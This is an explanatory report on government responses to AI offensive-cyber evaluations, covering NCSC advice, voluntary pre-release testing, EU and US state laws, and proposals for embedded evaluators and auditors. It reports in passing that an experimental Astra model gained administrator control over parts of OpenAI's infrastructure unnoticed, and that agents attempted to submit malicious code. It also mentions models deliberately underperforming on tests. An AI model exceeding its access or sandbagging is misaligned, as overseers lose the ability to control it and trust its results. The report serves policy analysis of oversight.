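The Zero Energy results led to official advice for British organisations on the day AISI published them. But the results did not give the government the power to hold back either Astra model, because AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. Governments that want more influence over releases must negotiate it or pass laws, and the European Union and several American states have started passing such laws.

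### From a test result to public advice

NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared alongside AISI's report on 1 December. In it, Peter Haigh told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also advised them to reduce what they expose to the internet and, according to Help Net Security, to fix flaws within hours rather than days.

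The evaluations support some of this advice much better than the rest:

| NCSC's advice | Support from the evaluations | What the NCSC had to add |
|---|---|---|
| Review risk analyses from 2025 or earlier | Strong, since models now complete network attacks that no public model could complete in 2025 | How attackers are likely to use this ability |
| Fix flaws in exposed systems within hours | Little from Zero Energy, more from tests on real software | How quickly criminals use published flaws |
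| Take unnecessary services off the internet | Little, because the agents could reach internal systems from the start | What British organisations leave exposed |
| Replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can patch or monitor | None, because Zero Energy had no such systems | How common these systems are |
| Monitor continuously and prepare to isolate machines | Some, because a typical attack lasted 15 hours or more | Whether real security teams would react in time |

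When a company reviews an old risk analysis, the list of important systems and the estimated cost of a day's outage may still be right. The assumptions about attackers need more attention, especially any claim that only a well-funded group could get past a particular defence.

The deadline of hours has better support from the FrontierCyber challenge in which GPT-5.6 Sol used a newly published fix to complete its attack within hours. A company that installs updates weekly would be too slow to stop an attacker who did this. But the fix appeared in the source code days before users could install it, so even users who met the deadline would have needed another defence in the meantime, such as keeping the program off the internet.

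Haigh's judgement that the newest models could "perhaps likely" compromise some British networks relies most on the NCSC's own knowledge. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) says the agency's assessment team draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations with old weaknesses that AI could find and exploit. AISI could not get this kind of evidence from a simulated network, but outsiders can't check how much of it supports Haigh's claim. The NCSC could help by publishing how often it finds particular weaknesses, such as unsupported machines connected to the internet, without naming the organisations.

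Haigh acknowledged that none of his advice was new but said it had become more urgent, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The British government had reacted similarly in April, when ministers wrote to business leaders after AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview. The letter cited AISI's finding that the model was better at attacks than any it had tested before, but also noted the limits of the test, The Record reports. The government told businesses to consider its Cyber Essentials certificate, require the same standards from suppliers and sign up for the NCSC's free warning service.

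The security technologist Bruce Schneier cautioned that early claims could overstate the immediate threat from Mythos, and noted that earlier AI tools had prompted similar warnings. He still thought organisations should reassess their defences because hacking tools were spreading. People can stop heeding warnings if the attacks don't come, but most of these defences also protect against ordinary criminals, so a company that acted on a premature warning would not have wasted its money.

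### Attacks and the limits of fast repair

In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September, software makers had issued fixes at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks.

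In December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there had been more attacks in November than in the previous six months, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. His comparison doesn't separate out attacks that used AI, and the increase could reflect organisations reporting more incidents. After an AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, many benefit claimants still could not use its online services on the fifth day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

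Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes the server it is attacking, but a hospital whose own agent crashes a server while repairing it may have to cancel appointments. Organisations therefore need to test changes before making them, which takes up some of the hours the NCSC wants them to work within.

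Some systems can't receive fixes. Expert Insights quotes the NCSC's Paul Chichester as saying "We can't patch everything", and he wants organisations to put more effort into how they design their networks. A factory that can't update an old control computer can at least block access to it from the office network.

Britain's NCSC and Department for Science, Innovation and Technology have invited companies to contribute to a national defence capability that uses AI agents. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* says that the two bodies aim to turn trials into products that can be sold widely. The problems they want to work on include automating repairs.

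Other defences will take years to put in place, so a government that waits for a model to pass a test before starting on them will start too late. In December, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare jointly warned that advances in AI could undermine the encryption that protects information online. They called for a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. According to LBC, about 70% of British internet traffic already has this protection, but the internal networks of some large organisations need much more work. The NCSC's chief, Richard Horne, said those organisations should aim to finish by January 2031.

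### Who sees a model before release

AISI has voluntary arrangements with several large developers. It describes continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026 that includes testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. AISI also shares its findings with national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It runs exercises with officials so that departments can plan for abilities that models don't yet have.

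The public usually learns less than governments do, and later. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model. The prime minister saw the findings before a speech on AI on 30 November, and AISI published them the next day. Defenders therefore got the NCSC's warning two weeks after the release. OpenAI says that AISI tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards. Those safeguards reduce the danger from ordinary users, but AISI could have warned defenders sooner by publishing a short notice of the result on release day and the technical report later.

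In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to submit new models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. AISI and CAISI also agreed in 2024 to test models together and share access. That year they jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before their work on Kimi K3.

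President Trump created a separate, voluntary route for pre-release review by executive order on 2 June 2026. The order gave the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to decide which models pose enough cyber risk to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then offer the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. Officials may not turn the review into a licence or permit requirement (TechTarget, *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, 2026), and they gain no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

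In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the review process and the definition of a frontier model among the open questions. The government finished the framework soon afterwards. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports that the framework asks companies to share previews of powerful new models. Officials had not published the text by 10 September.

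GPT-6 Astra went through this review, and Sam Altman said officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. Officials may have studied the safeguards closely and found them sufficient, or they may have lacked the time or a clear standard for objecting. A full 30-day review would have had to begin by 4 August, almost as soon as the government had finished the framework. Without the text of the framework or the officials' findings, the fact that they asked for no changes is weak evidence that the model was safe to release.

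Companies can still face some pressure to comply with a voluntary review. The Decoder points to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that the government will press companies to get what it wants. ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up* describes the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and treats the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos as a sign of tension between American authorities and developers. A company that depends on government contracts might delay a model if officials asked, even without a rule requiring it. Such pressure could prevent a dangerous release, but a government could also use it to punish a company for something unrelated to safety, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was happening.

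### What the law requires

Binding rules give governments more than a request. The main ones differ in what they demand and when:

| Rule | In force | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025, for developers who sign it | Follow detailed standards for testing, outside evaluation and release decisions |
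| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety plan, summarise risk assessments and report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's audit requirement | 2028 | Undergo independent audits |

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that directly requires developers to test a model and gives a regulator wide powers over the outcome. Article 55 requires up-to-date evaluations, including adversarial testing, for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.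 Developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so these powers are more likely to limit a model already on the market than to delay its launch.

The Code of Practice covers much of what the Act leaves out about how to run a good cyber test, and signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks, including cyber offence. The Code's description of that risk covers lowering the barriers for attackers as well as automating attacks, so a developer that tested only autonomous hacking would leave part of the risk unexamined.

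It also requires evaluators to try to draw out as much ability as a realistic attacker could, and to guard against a model deliberately doing badly. A signatory that reported only a score from a low token limit would have trouble defending that score, because a well-funded attacker could easily pay for more tokens.

Developers that sign the Code must normally bring in independent evaluators as well as testing models themselves. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Developers must also set acceptable levels of risk in advance and hold back or restrict a model that exceeds them. The Code therefore requires developers to act on a bad result, but lets them choose most of the risk levels, much as they choose their own capability thresholds.

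California's law depends still more on the developer's choices. A company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were. The law doesn't require outside evaluators or say what result should stop a release. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, such as breaking a promise in its plan, but not for promising little.

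California defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The definition covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but has no similar provision for a model that helps a human hacker. Testing a model acting alone on a cyber range therefore fits the definition better than measuring how much it helps human attackers, even though people using AI may do great harm. The incident reporting rules also have gaps. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not have to be reported under California's definition of a critical safety incident.

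New York broadly follows California in relying mainly on disclosure, but it has a shorter general deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois will require outside audits, which California and New York do not, but only from the start of 2028. At its pace in the second half of 2026, OpenAI would release about five more models before then.

Britain has no equivalent law. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the security rules for essential services and bring more IT providers under them. The House of Lords added a clause that would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller, in *Cyber security*, objects that the clause would miss companies that never had oversight of their agents, and that reporting a near miss would remain voluntary. He works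 for the security company HelmGuard, which may gain from stricter monitoring rules, but the AISI incident supports his point about near misses. Evaluators learned a great deal from what the agents had tried to do, even though a maintainer refused the malicious code.

### Embedded evaluators and registered auditors

A newer proposal would put outside evaluators inside AI companies to follow a model through training instead of seeing it shortly before release. A government review in the last 30 days before launch may come too late to prevent accidents during internal testing. In one such test, according to Yeni Şafak, an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and staff did not notice immediately.

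An embedded evaluator without access to the right records would also have missed it. To be useful, evaluators need to see live monitoring, failed tests and incident reports, and to choose some of the tests themselves. They also need a way to report serious problems to a regulator without the company's permission. If the company can dismiss them or edit everything they publish, their presence may reassure the public without giving it much new information.

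Evaluators who work closely with one company may come to share its staff's assumptions or hope for a job there. Evaluators at different companies may also use different tests, which would make it harder to compare models. Rotating the evaluators and giving each team a common set of tests would reduce both problems.

Registered auditors would be more independent of the developer. A public body would decide which firms are qualified, set standards for them and remove those that do poor work. Registration would help a developer show that its evaluator is competent, and an auditor that approved a weak assessment could lose its place on the register. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives a firm that wants repeat business a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce that incentive by assigning the auditors and collecting the fees itself.

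The scope of an audit matters as much as who pays for it. Suppose a developer promises in its published plan to test a model's cyber ability with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. An auditor who checks only whether the developer kept its promise would approve the test, even if the model could do far more with 50 million. To catch this, the auditor would also have to judge the plan itself. That takes technical skill, and few people can build or assess a difficult cyber range.

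### Common measurement practice

Regulators can make little use of other countries' results if every evaluator works differently. AISI helped launch what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to develop common methods. In July 2025, members of several countries' institutes tested agents together on cybersecurity, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In February 2026 the network described where its members agreed and which questions remained open, and it met in Seoul that July to continue its work on best practice.

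The countries would benefit from agreeing on how to report tests, even if they never used the same test. If two institutes both stated their token limits, scaffolds and numbers of attempts, a regulator could see whether a difference between their scores came from the models or the test conditions. A shared cyber range would allow closer comparison, but a leak in one country would spoil the test for all of them. Sharing a range might also concentrate attention on one design and its mistakes, like the router error in Zero Energy.

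The network can't require a developer to take part or a government to act. AISI has also made separate agreements with Germany and Australia, which may be quicker to carry out because fewer governments have to agree. Burnham wants to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda when Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and The Jakarta Post reports that he hopes for a global agreement. A shared way to measure dangerous cyber ability would help, since countries would otherwise find it hard to enforce a limit on it.

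### The case for and against mandatory testing

OpenAI has called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, along with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. A good reason to require such testing is that it would be independent of developers, who now choose their own tests and can leave out an evaluator whose findings they dislike.

Mandatory testing would also let outsiders compare how two companies' safeguards perform under the same conditions, which they could not do when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. A law could also cover developers that refuse all voluntary testing, whose models may need it most.

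The costs depend on what the law requires. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost only about $2,000, but building a range takes far more work. CAISI's small budget would have to pay for new ranges, secure computers and specialists who can earn far more elsewhere. If the government made testing compulsory without giving the centre more money, developers would face delays and might get poor tests.

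Large companies can bear delays from compulsory reviews more easily than small ones. The Decoder suggests that such reviews would favour well-funded developers and might restrict cheaper Chinese open-weight models or exclude them from the American market. A law requiring reviews couldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded. Applying it only to models close to the best available would protect most small developers, but regulators would have to keep updating the threshold as cheaper models improved.

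Secret tests create conflict because developers can't check them for mistakes before they affect a release. National security agencies may also classify the findings, which would keep them from organisations that need to defend themselves. An independent reviewer with access to both the test and the model's transcripts could settle disputes, and the government could publish the result without giving details of the attack.

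Evaluators also have little time between releases. At OpenAI's recent pace, a 30-day review would take up more than two-fifths of that interval. Testing during development would shorten the wait before release, but evaluators would still need to repeat important tests on the final version because results can change substantially between checkpoints, as Mythos Preview's did.

The most serious objection is to laws that name a particular test or pass mark. A rule written in April 2026 might have required special protections for any model that completed The Last Ones. By July, that rule would have covered Kimi K3 because it succeeded once in ten attempts, and would have treated it the same as GPT-6 Astra, which is far more capable. Developers may also build models that can solve a test before legislators can amend the law.

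A law can avoid most of this by requiring developers to give a qualified outside body access to each powerful model, and letting that body choose and replace the tests. It could also require publication of the main results and test conditions, and a written explanation when a developer releases a model despite a serious warning. This would preserve independence and much of the comparability without fixing a score in law. It is harder to decide whether the outside body should also be able to delay a release. A short power to delay, with a deadline and a right of appeal, would be easier to justify than an indefinite one, because a model's success on a familiar flaw can be mistaken for a new ability, and the tests can't measure how well the world's networks would hold up.
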